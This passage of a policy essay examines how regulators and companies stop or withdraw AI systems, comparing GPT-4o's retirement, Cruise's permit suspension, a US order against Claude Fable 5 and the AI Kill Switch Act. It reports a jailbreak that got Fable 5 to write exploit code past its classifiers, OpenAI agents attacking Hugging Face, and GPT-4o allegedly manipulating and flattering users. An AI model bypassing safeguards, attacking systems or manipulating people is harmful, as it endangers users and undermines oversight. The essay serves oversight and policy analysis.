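Publishing the weights is the worst choice for a model withdrawn as dangerous, because it gives up the power to withdraw the model again. The coalition replies that in 2024 OpenAI itself rated GPT-4o a low risk for hacking, biological weapons and autonomous action. But the plaintiffs in the lawsuits allege that the model manipulated vulnerable people, and low ratings for other dangers don't address that allegation.

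The best reason to keep a model is that the decision to stop it may have been wrong. OpenAI corrected its August 2025 mistake within days, which it could not have done if it had deleted GPT-4o. A stored model is also evidence. A court that wants to know how GPT-4o would have answered a suicidal user needs the version that person used, along with its system prompt and the records of the conversation. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness by May 2025, so one stored copy would not be enough. A company facing lawsuits may want old versions gone, so an overseer should not let the company alone decide whether to delete them.

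The main argument for deleting a model is that it could be stolen, and the strength of that argument depends on what the model can do. A thief who broke into OpenAI's servers would gain far more from its newest model than from GPT-4o, so deleting GPT-4o would reduce the danger very little. But if a developer cannot secure a model with critical cyber capabilities, such as Astra, the harm from one theft could easily outweigh the value of the evidence. Anthropic accepted this in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which called for deleting weights that it could not keep secure.

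The company itself might also put an archived model back into use, perhaps under new managers or a new owner. Popular demand makes this more likely. Eight months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, the main petition to restore it was still open and had 23,930 signatures. Deleting the original weights would prevent the company from restoring the model, but it would not affect imitations trained by users. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that before the retirement, some users were already using GPT-4o through the API to train their own versions at home, though these may be poor imitations.

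For most retired models, a sealed archive is the better default, provided that the company cannot open it alone. The developer could encrypt the weights, store them offline and divide the key between itself and the oversight body, so that neither could restore the model without the other. Researchers and courts could apply to run the model on isolated computers. The oversight body could also set a date, such as the end of any lawsuits, for deciding whether to keep the model. If it chose deletion, both holders could destroy their parts of the key, which would make every encrypted copy useless, even any that nobody could find. Unencrypted copies would still work, so the oversight body would have to make sure none remained when it sealed the archive.

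## The suspension of Cruise's robotaxi permits

On 24 October 2023, two California agencies suspended the permission of Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), to run taxis without drivers. One of its cars had dragged a pedestrian along the street three weeks earlier, and state officials believed that Cruise had kept this from them. The agencies already had the power to act and did not need a court order or Cruise's consent, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when to withdraw GPT-4o. The driverless service never reopened, but GM, rather than the state, ended the business more than a year later.

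### Permits from two agencies

A company needed permission from two state agencies to sell driverless rides in California in 2023. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) assesses whether the cars are safe, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger carriers. The programmes that the California Public Utilities Commission (2020) created required a company to hold both a DMV deployment permit and a carrier's permit. The DMV also issued separate permits for testing cars with and without a safety driver, a person who sits in the car ready to take over.

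| Permission | What it allowed | Grounds for suspension | Status after 24 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV deployment permit | Commercial service | Unsafe vehicles; misrepresented safety information | Suspended |
| DMV driverless testing permit | Tests with nobody at the wheel | A practice that endangers people on the road; an act or omission that makes testing an unreasonable risk | Suspended |
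| DMV permit for testing with a safety driver | Supervised tests | The DMV cited none | Still valid |
| Commission's carrier authority | Carrying passengers | Loss of the DMV permit; breach of the commission's own rules | Suspended |

The table lists only the grounds that mattered here. The California Code of Regulations also let the DMV suspend a deployment permit if the cars had functions the company had not disclosed, or if their driving technology was under an open federal recall.

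The DMV had already restricted Cruise's driverless service before it decided to stop it. On 10 August, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) approved an expansion of the service. But a week later the DMV ordered Cruise to halve its fleet of 300 cars while the agency investigated several incidents, including a crash with a fire truck, CalMatters (2023) reported.

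A commission spokesperson told CalMatters that the two agencies had made their October decisions separately. But the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), issued that December, says Cruise lost its authority to carry passengers in driverless cars because of the DMV's suspension. The ruling adds that the commission could still suspend Cruise after the DMV lifted its suspension. So the DMV could stop the service on its own, but either agency could keep it from restarting.

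### The collision and the briefings

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over out of traffic. The car drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour, with the woman underneath.

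More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company briefed officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later reconstructed those briefings in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the commission. Staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video at three meetings, including those with the DMV and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to the DMV or NHTSA at those meetings. That afternoon the video played properly for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who noticed the car's second movement and asked about it.

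The DMV gives a harsher account. It says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the rest from another agency, which a spokesperson identified to CalMatters as NHTSA. The California Highway Patrol, whose officers attended the same meeting, supported the DMV's account. Cruise insisted it had shown the complete video several times.

On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for the full footage. Cruise first presented a longer video without the camera angles that showed the dragging most clearly. It sent the original on 13 October, only after officials objected. The commission had heard about the collision by telephone and received the video on 19 October.

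Cruise's driverless cars stayed on California's roads for 22 days after the collision. Cruise's silence explains roughly the first half of that delay. But the DMV then had the full video for eleven days before it acted, so the stop was quick only once the DMV had decided on it.

### The suspension and the national halt

On the morning of 24 October Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the DMV's director to ask whether anything could prevent a suspension. His colleagues asked for one more day of talks. The DMV issued its orders that morning anyway, taking about 150 robotaxis off the road in San Francisco. Police could impound any car that Cruise ran under a suspended permit. Cruise could request a hearing, which the DMV had to hold within 21 days for the deployment permit, but a request did not delay the suspension. A mistaken suspension would therefore have kept Cruise's cars off the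 road until the hearing, but letting them run during an appeal would have left the public to bear the risk.

California's orders had no force in other states, and Cruise also operated in Arizona and Texas. Cruise voluntarily paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October. Its reasons included the DMV's decision and a new estimate that the software fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles by then, but a much larger fleet would probably have had another such collision.

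In early November Cruise recalled the driverless software installed on 950 cars nationwide. NHTSA (2023) recorded that Cruise had already sent an update wirelessly to the cars it was testing with safety drivers, and would repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car still after it hit the woman.

### Unsafe cars and missing facts

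The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the deployment permit gives two separate grounds. The first is that the cars were not safe for the public, because one drove on with a person underneath, which showed that they "may lack the ability" to respond safely to such an accident. The second is that Cruise misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the second movement. In a parallel *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the driverless testing permit, the DMV treated the omission itself as an unreasonable risk to the public, because without the facts it could not assess the cars properly or in time.

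The safety and misrepresentation grounds call for different evidence and different remedies. To show that the cars were unsafe, the DMV had to generalise from one accident to the whole fleet before Cruise had finished analysing the accident. Cruise could address that concern with a software update. To show misrepresentation, the DMV only had to compare what Cruise told it with what Cruise knew. Fixing that problem would require Cruise to change how it dealt with regulators.

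A regulator that relies on a company's own data cannot easily find out whether a product is safe while it distrusts that data. A fine would punish the company for being evasive but would not resolve this problem. Suspending the service may still seem excessive, since an evasive company's product can be perfectly safe. Suspension is easier to defend as a temporary measure, until the regulator has the missing facts and can judge the system on its performance.

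The same reasoning applies to AI developers, whose overseers depend even more on what the company tells them. A developer that leaves a failed safety test out of its report gives its regulator a reason to pause the model, even before anyone knows how serious the failure was. For this to work, the law has to cover omissions. Cruise said in its defence that it had played the whole video. If that is true, the DMV was wrong about what it had been shown, but Cruise still did not mention the most important fact about the accident at the meeting.

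### The law firm's review and the penalties

Quinn Emanuel examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead officials, partly because Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the day of the briefings. Some evidence does suggest intent, such as employees' descriptions of colleagues as relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

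The review had limits. Cruise and GM paid for it, the lawyers interviewed no regulators, and a forensic analysis could not determine which video the DMV had seen. Stanford CIS (2024) also noted that the firm was still reviewing documents when it reported and that some witnesses were unavailable, partly because Cruise had laid off staff. The commission still relied on the review and declined a request from San Francisco's transport agency for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

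In its December ruling, the commission accused Cruise of withholding the full facts for 15 days and said a company could break commission rules without intending to mislead. Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and asked for mediation. The California Public Utilities Commission (2024) refused mediation because Cruise was the only party to the case and would have had no one to negotiate with. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise eventually paid $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days.

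Federal penalties were larger. Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that a settlement with NHTSA required Cruise to pay $1.5 million, file regular reports on its operations and meet the agency every quarter. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also investigated, as Cruise confirmed in IoT World Today's *Cruise Under DOJ Investigation Following Published Report on Self-Driving Taxi Accident*. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, which suggests that the law firm's finding on intent was too lenient.

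These sums were small for a company backed by GM. The suspension did far more harm, because it closed the San Francisco service and delayed the expansion that Cruise's plans depended on. By mid-December 2023, Cruise had announced it was cutting 24 percent of its workforce, and much of its senior leadership had left. A regulator that could only impose fines would have had much less influence over the company.

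### From pause to closure

The California DMV set no end date for the suspension. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said the department would reinstate the permits only once Cruise had met its requirements "to the department's satisfaction". The DMV gave Cruise eight questions to answer. Cruise had to identify the cause of the accident, show how it had tested its changes, and describe new procedures and training for encounters with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. It also had to explain why it had not shared complete footage at first and how it would do so in future.

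These conditions were more specific than OpenAI's promise to resume training when it was confident in its safeguards. Cruise knew what evidence to produce, and an outside body would judge it. But the questions did not include a pass mark, such as how many simulated accidents the new software had to handle correctly. Because the permits were separate, Cruise could return in stages, first with safety drivers, then in driverless tests and finally with paying passengers.

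Cruise completed only the first stage. In 2024 it returned to public roads with people at the wheel, starting in Phoenix. It recalled its software that year because cars could brake unexpectedly. NHTSA noted at the time that Cruise had updated its supervised test fleet and that its driverless cars had not yet returned to service.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money it would take to expand and growing competition. It in effect repurposed Cruise's technology by moving the technical work into driver-assistance systems for cars that people own. NHTSA closed the federal investigation on 14 January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that Cruise had ceased operations and that no version of its automated driving system was running on public roads. By then the agency had analysed 2,759 reports from Cruise. They included five collisions with pedestrians,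 three of which caused injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the person.

California only suspended Cruise's permits, but GM made the pause permanent by giving up the robotaxi business. The suspension must have made the business harder to justify, though GM might have given it up anyway. A regulator should expect that a long pause may become final without any further order, because the owner has to keep paying engineers while the system earns nothing.

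### What a frontier model lacks

The stop took effect within hours largely because Cruise and GM owned every car. One company could call in the whole fleet and knew how many cars it had, and police could see whether it had obeyed. The collision happened on a public street, so Cruise could not have hidden it entirely. San Francisco could also easily manage without 150 taxis, especially as Waymo, Cruise's main rival, was still running.

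A frontier developer that keeps its weights private shares the first of these advantages, and can cut off its customers about as fast as Cruise took its cars off the road. But developers in the United States generally do not need a permit to run a model, so an agency has no permit to suspend. The closest equivalent is the European Union's power to restrict a model's availability on its market or withdraw it.

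Officials could watch Cruise's cars in traffic, but they cannot watch a model that only its developer's staff are using. If the weights are stolen or published, no agency can count the people running the model. Stopping a widely used model is also likely to cost more than removing a small taxi fleet. A licensing law could supply the missing permit but would not solve these other problems. A permit from one state would also have limited reach, since Cruise's halt outside California was voluntary.

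### California's rules since the suspension

California has since given officials more options short of suspending a whole service. Since July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 has allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance when a car with no driver to ticket breaks a traffic rule. Emergency officials can also direct a company to keep its cars out of an area. An AI regulator could use similar powers to respond to minor failures early and build a record, so that its first intervention did not have to be a complete stop.

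The DMV has also amended its deployment rules to create a separate application for companies that already hold a deployment permit and want to change certain conditions under which their cars operate (California DMV, 2025). This lets the department review a service again as it changes. A similar rule for AI models would need to cover changes in a model's behaviour as well as in where and how a company offers it. Otherwise it would miss updates like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

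## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July. The department relied on export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Unlike California in Cruise's case, it had no permit to suspend. The department had never used export-control law to stop a frontier model, and several lawyers doubt that the law gives it this power.

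### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5, the public version, has more safeguards than Mythos 5, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous hacking help. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defensive work.

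Within two days, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, but on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests on its own initiative or at the government's request. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

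Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Accounts differ on the 90-minute deadline that followed. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials telephoned at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown on Anthropic's Fable model* links the deadline to the formal letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. The Axios account fits the timeline better, because users kept access until about 10 p.m., more than four hours after the letter. If that account is right, the 90 minutes applied to an informal demand, and the order about foreign nationals took effect at once.

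Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day. Some secondary accounts wrongly put the return on 18 June, the day four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about the model's "continued unavailability" in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. Herrera and Nolan reported that evening that both models were still offline.

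### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco as well as one in Paris, and it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models.

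Anthropic already blocked access from hostile countries, but a user's location does not reveal their citizenship. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), published that evening, says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted Fable 5 withdrawn from Americans too. That is plausible, since they had asked for a complete withdrawal a few hours earlier. But such an order stops a model for everyone only while its developer cannot check users' nationality. If Anthropic began checking passports, the same order would leave the model available to Americans, including any who wanted to misuse it.

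The newsletter Claude Marketplaces told developers that new sessions fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or to the user's default. API requests that named Fable 5 returned an error. Anthropic's statement did not cover conversations or agent tasks already under way, so a business with an agent halfway through a job had to find out for itself what the agent had finished.

Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer for it to return. Anthropic gave a date for its own products but promised only to restore access through the cloud services "as quickly as possible". The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to check whether any supplier was still sending requests to the suspended models, and to record when access ended. An overseer would want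 the same records, because a developer's announcement does not prove that every reseller has stopped providing access.

According to the think tank CEPA, the shutdown gave users abroad no time to prepare and hurt defenders of computer systems as well as any attackers. Competitors used the resulting anger to promote alternatives. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", Lawfare reported, and the American contractor Palantir urged customers to consider models with published weights. If many customers follow Palantir's advice, an order meant to control a dangerous ability will have moved them to models that no government can recall.

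### Whether answering a request is an export

Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, can send one without first consulting the public. It has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, nobody had used the method so broadly before.

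Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first is a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. He wrote that the models might reach military-intelligence users in those countries, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the order covered foreign nationals from every country, including US allies, and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The second provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

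The main dispute is about what Anthropic exports when someone in another country sends Fable 5 a question. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possible answers. The first is the model's weights, which fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would apply only to the foreign employees who handle them.

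The second possibility is the model's output. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include hacking tools. On this theory, the department could restrict answers that help someone build such a tool, but it would need a further reason to ban harmless answers. It might argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the two. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter applied to the models themselves and named no controlled items that their answers would help produce.

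To reach ordinary users, the order had to cover access to the running model. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A Fable 5 user sends a request and gets a reply without seeing the weights or the code.

The department's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory could use access to Fable 5 to copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on a large number of another model's answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with recovering a program's source code from the version that computers run. That is difficult but possible, yet export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreign national in the US as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect, since Anthropic says that foreign laboratories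 have extracted abilities from its models. Even so, the risk of distillation would justify limits on very heavy use much better than a ban on every foreign user.

Congress also seems to have thought that existing law did not cover remote access. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to it. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless gives the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of capability they exist to govern. This is a good reason to think the government can control the model, but it does not show that using the model counts as exporting it.

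Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view looks closer to the truth where ordinary users are concerned. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted it. Anthropic obeyed and negotiated. It had strong reasons to comply with even a doubtful order, because Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

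### What the bypass showed

The government's concerns went beyond the Amazon report. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had also added about 50 organisations to an approved list for the earlier Mythos model, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

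Another official gave a different reason, telling Axios in remarks quoted by Transformer that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security was stronger, which might take a few weeks. The two reasons call for different restart criteria. A better classifier would be enough if the bypass was the reason for the order, but nothing Anthropic did to Fable 5 would be enough if the government needed time to protect its own systems.

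Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in these results because they supported its case for restoring access to Fable 5.

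Some outside evidence supports them. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, concluded that the Amazon report showed ordinary defensive work, though she received the report from Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that several other models could reproduce the reported results, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The signatories were not Anthropic employees, but many work in cybersecurity, a field where people wanted the model back. The government has not published evidence to the contrary, so on the public record the bypass seems to have given an attacker little that was new.

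This does not completely answer the government's concern. Only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from Mythos 5's hacking abilities, so a small failure might have been a sign of a larger, undiscovered one. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Mythos 5's break-ins during Anthropic's faulty tests partly support officials' general worry about the underlying model, but a ban on foreign users would not have stopped Anthropic's American staff from running those tests.

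Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure covers one known technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks others. An attacker can also try many times. If exactly 1 percent of attempts succeeded and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Repeated attempts are easier to notice, though, and Anthropic says the information that gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

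There seems to be no independent measurement of the 99 percent figure. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its findings. If Anthropic has described them correctly, they weaken the case for the order, because the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had considered inadequate.

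Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, but gives no rate. The admission is credible because signatories of the open letter had already complained that Fable 5's original safeguards refused basic defensive tasks. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers it instead.

### The terms of return

Lutnick's partial approval of 26 June removed the licence requirement for sharing Mythos 5 with listed organisations and their foreign employees, and with Anthropic's own foreign staff. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions, as Axios reported in *Commerce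 Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government restored the more dangerous version first, to users it had chosen. This order is sensible for a staged restart because a few known organisations are easier to watch than the public.

When he lifted the controls on 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic was more specific in its own announcement, promising to give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, lend them staff and computing power, and tell officials quickly about significant bypasses.

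None of these terms includes a test that Fable 5 had to pass. Commerce did not publish what Anthropic had to prove, whereas California gave Cruise eight questions to answer. No law required a developer to obtain approval for a model, but Lutnick wrote publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). After the order was lifted, Anthropic continued to coordinate with officials over who else could use Mythos 5, even though it no longer needed a licence to export it.

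### Four criteria for judging a bypass

Governments and developers had no agreed way to tell a serious bypass from a minor one. Anthropic has begun drafting a method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The current proposal scores a bypass on four criteria. The first two cover what an attacker gains, and the other two cover how soon the bypass could cause real harm. The Amazon bypass gets a mixed result on these criteria.

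| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It lets people do far more than they could with existing tools, including weaker models | Low, if Anthropic and the open letter are right about other models |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Apparently low, since it unlocked a narrow set of tasks |
| Ease of use in attacks | It takes little skill and works on the first or second try | Uncertain: Anthropic called the bypass simple, but Moussouris described a manual process with several steps |
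| Discoverability | It is widely known or easy to find without specialist knowledge | Probably moderate: experts found it within two days, but it was not widely available online |

Anthropic told officials that the bypass was simple in order to play it down, but under its own criteria a simple bypass is more dangerous. How an assessor combines the scores therefore matters a great deal. Adding them up could make an easy bypass that unlocks nothing new look fairly serious. It would make more sense to consider capability gain first and use the other scores only when the gain is substantial.

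One weakness of measuring the gain against existing tools is that a bypass of any given strength will score lower as widely available models get better at hacking, even though attacks are becoming easier overall. An assessor also needs to ask whether a minor bypass points to a deeper fault in the safeguards, as the government feared with Fable 5, but the four criteria do not cover that directly.

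The proposal also does not specify when a developer should withdraw a model. For the most severe class, such as a bypass that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin "deploying preliminary mitigations" at once, which could mean a pause or only a new filter. A government would still need its own threshold for ordering a stop, and should not rely on the developer to score the severity.

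### A fast stop with secret reasons

The order took both models offline about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent, far faster than California stopped Cruise's cars. Anthropic's trustees would have struggled to act as quickly. The government had no technical control over the models, but it knew which company to order and could threaten penalties. A similar order would do little to stop people using a model whose weights had been published, and export rules may exempt such weights as widely available software.

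The need to act quickly does not explain why the government gave Anthropic so little explanation. Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic had to guess which report officials were relying on. The government had good reason to keep the technique secret from the public, but much less reason to keep the evidence from the company that had to fix the problem.

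The best defence of the procedure is that officials talked to Anthropic before issuing the order and, according to one source who spoke to Axios, would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. However, a few hours of phone calls did not give Anthropic a chance to answer written evidence in front of an independent decision-maker. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times in advance and heard no objection.

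Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to. Because the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, a single department could impose the restriction with fewer checks than it would need to grant an exception.

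The secrecy also made it hard to tell whether the government was acting because of the risk or because of its dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had called the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as further proof that the label was right. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities in the same way. But they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, which suggests the concern was not only about Anthropic.

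On the public evidence, the order looks like a false stop, or at least a much broader stop than the bypass justified. The government may hold secret evidence that would change this judgment, but even then a narrower measure was available. Anthropic already sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so officials could have asked it to send every cybersecurity request there while experts examined the Amazon report. That would have restricted the ability they feared and left Fable 5 running for everything else. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) also criticises the lack of proportionate remedies.

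### Proposed repairs

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* proposes three changes, starting with the Commerce Department publishing its criteria for restricting a model already in use. The criteria would cover which abilities prompt a review, how to tell a fixable fault from an emergency, how much notice a company receives, and how it can appeal. Congress would then put the criteria into law.

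The second change would separate testing a model from the power to stop it. CAISI would evaluate models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. This would make it harder to use a stop as punishment, if CAISI could resist political pressure. CAISI currently has too little money for the task and no confirmed director. Developers might tell CAISI less if their disclosures could lead to a ban, so reviews under the proposal would not depend on what companies volunteer.

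Under the third change, the government would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The time limit would not have shortened the 19-day Fable 5 shutdown. The harm requirement would have mattered more, because nobody had publicly shown that the bypass had hurt anyone. But that requirement may be too strict. If officials found a universal bypass that attackers had not yet used, they would have to wait for the damage to begin. A finding of serious and imminent harm would be a better test for an emergency order.

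An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, offered an early chance to adopt some of this. It gave agencies until 1 August to design a way for developers to share new models with the government before release. But the scheme was to be voluntary, and the process for deciding which models it covered was to be classified. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary route. By then Congress was considering another approach, the AI Kill Switch Act, which includes an appeals procedure.

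## The AI Kill Switch Act and rival American proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down or shut off a powerful AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

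In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors justified the bill by citing two recent events, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5, for which the government "had to awkwardly use an export law". But it is doubtful that the bill would have applied to the Hugging Face attack, and it almost certainly would not have applied to Fable 5.

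### Which companies and systems the bill covers

Lieu's published draft of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, so the version he introduced ten days later may differ in places. The draft covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product containing one, and offers it to third parties through an API, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The draft exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

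The revenue test is ambiguous because "technology" could mean a single model or a whole product line, such as Claude. If it means a single model, Fable 5 would not have met the test on the day of its release, because it had earned nothing the year before. Every new model would be exempt until at least the following January, during the months when people know least about it. Reading "technology" as a product line avoids this problem. As computing gets cheaper, developers will also be able to train more powerful models without reaching the cost test's $100 million threshold.

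The secretary could correct both problems. The bill requires the secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the systems' importance to national security and how companies make their model weights available.

### Throttling before shutdown

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect computer networks and essential services. CISA would have 90 days to write a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to stop a model's inference, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use that poses a risk, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report a covered incident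 within 15 days of learning about it.

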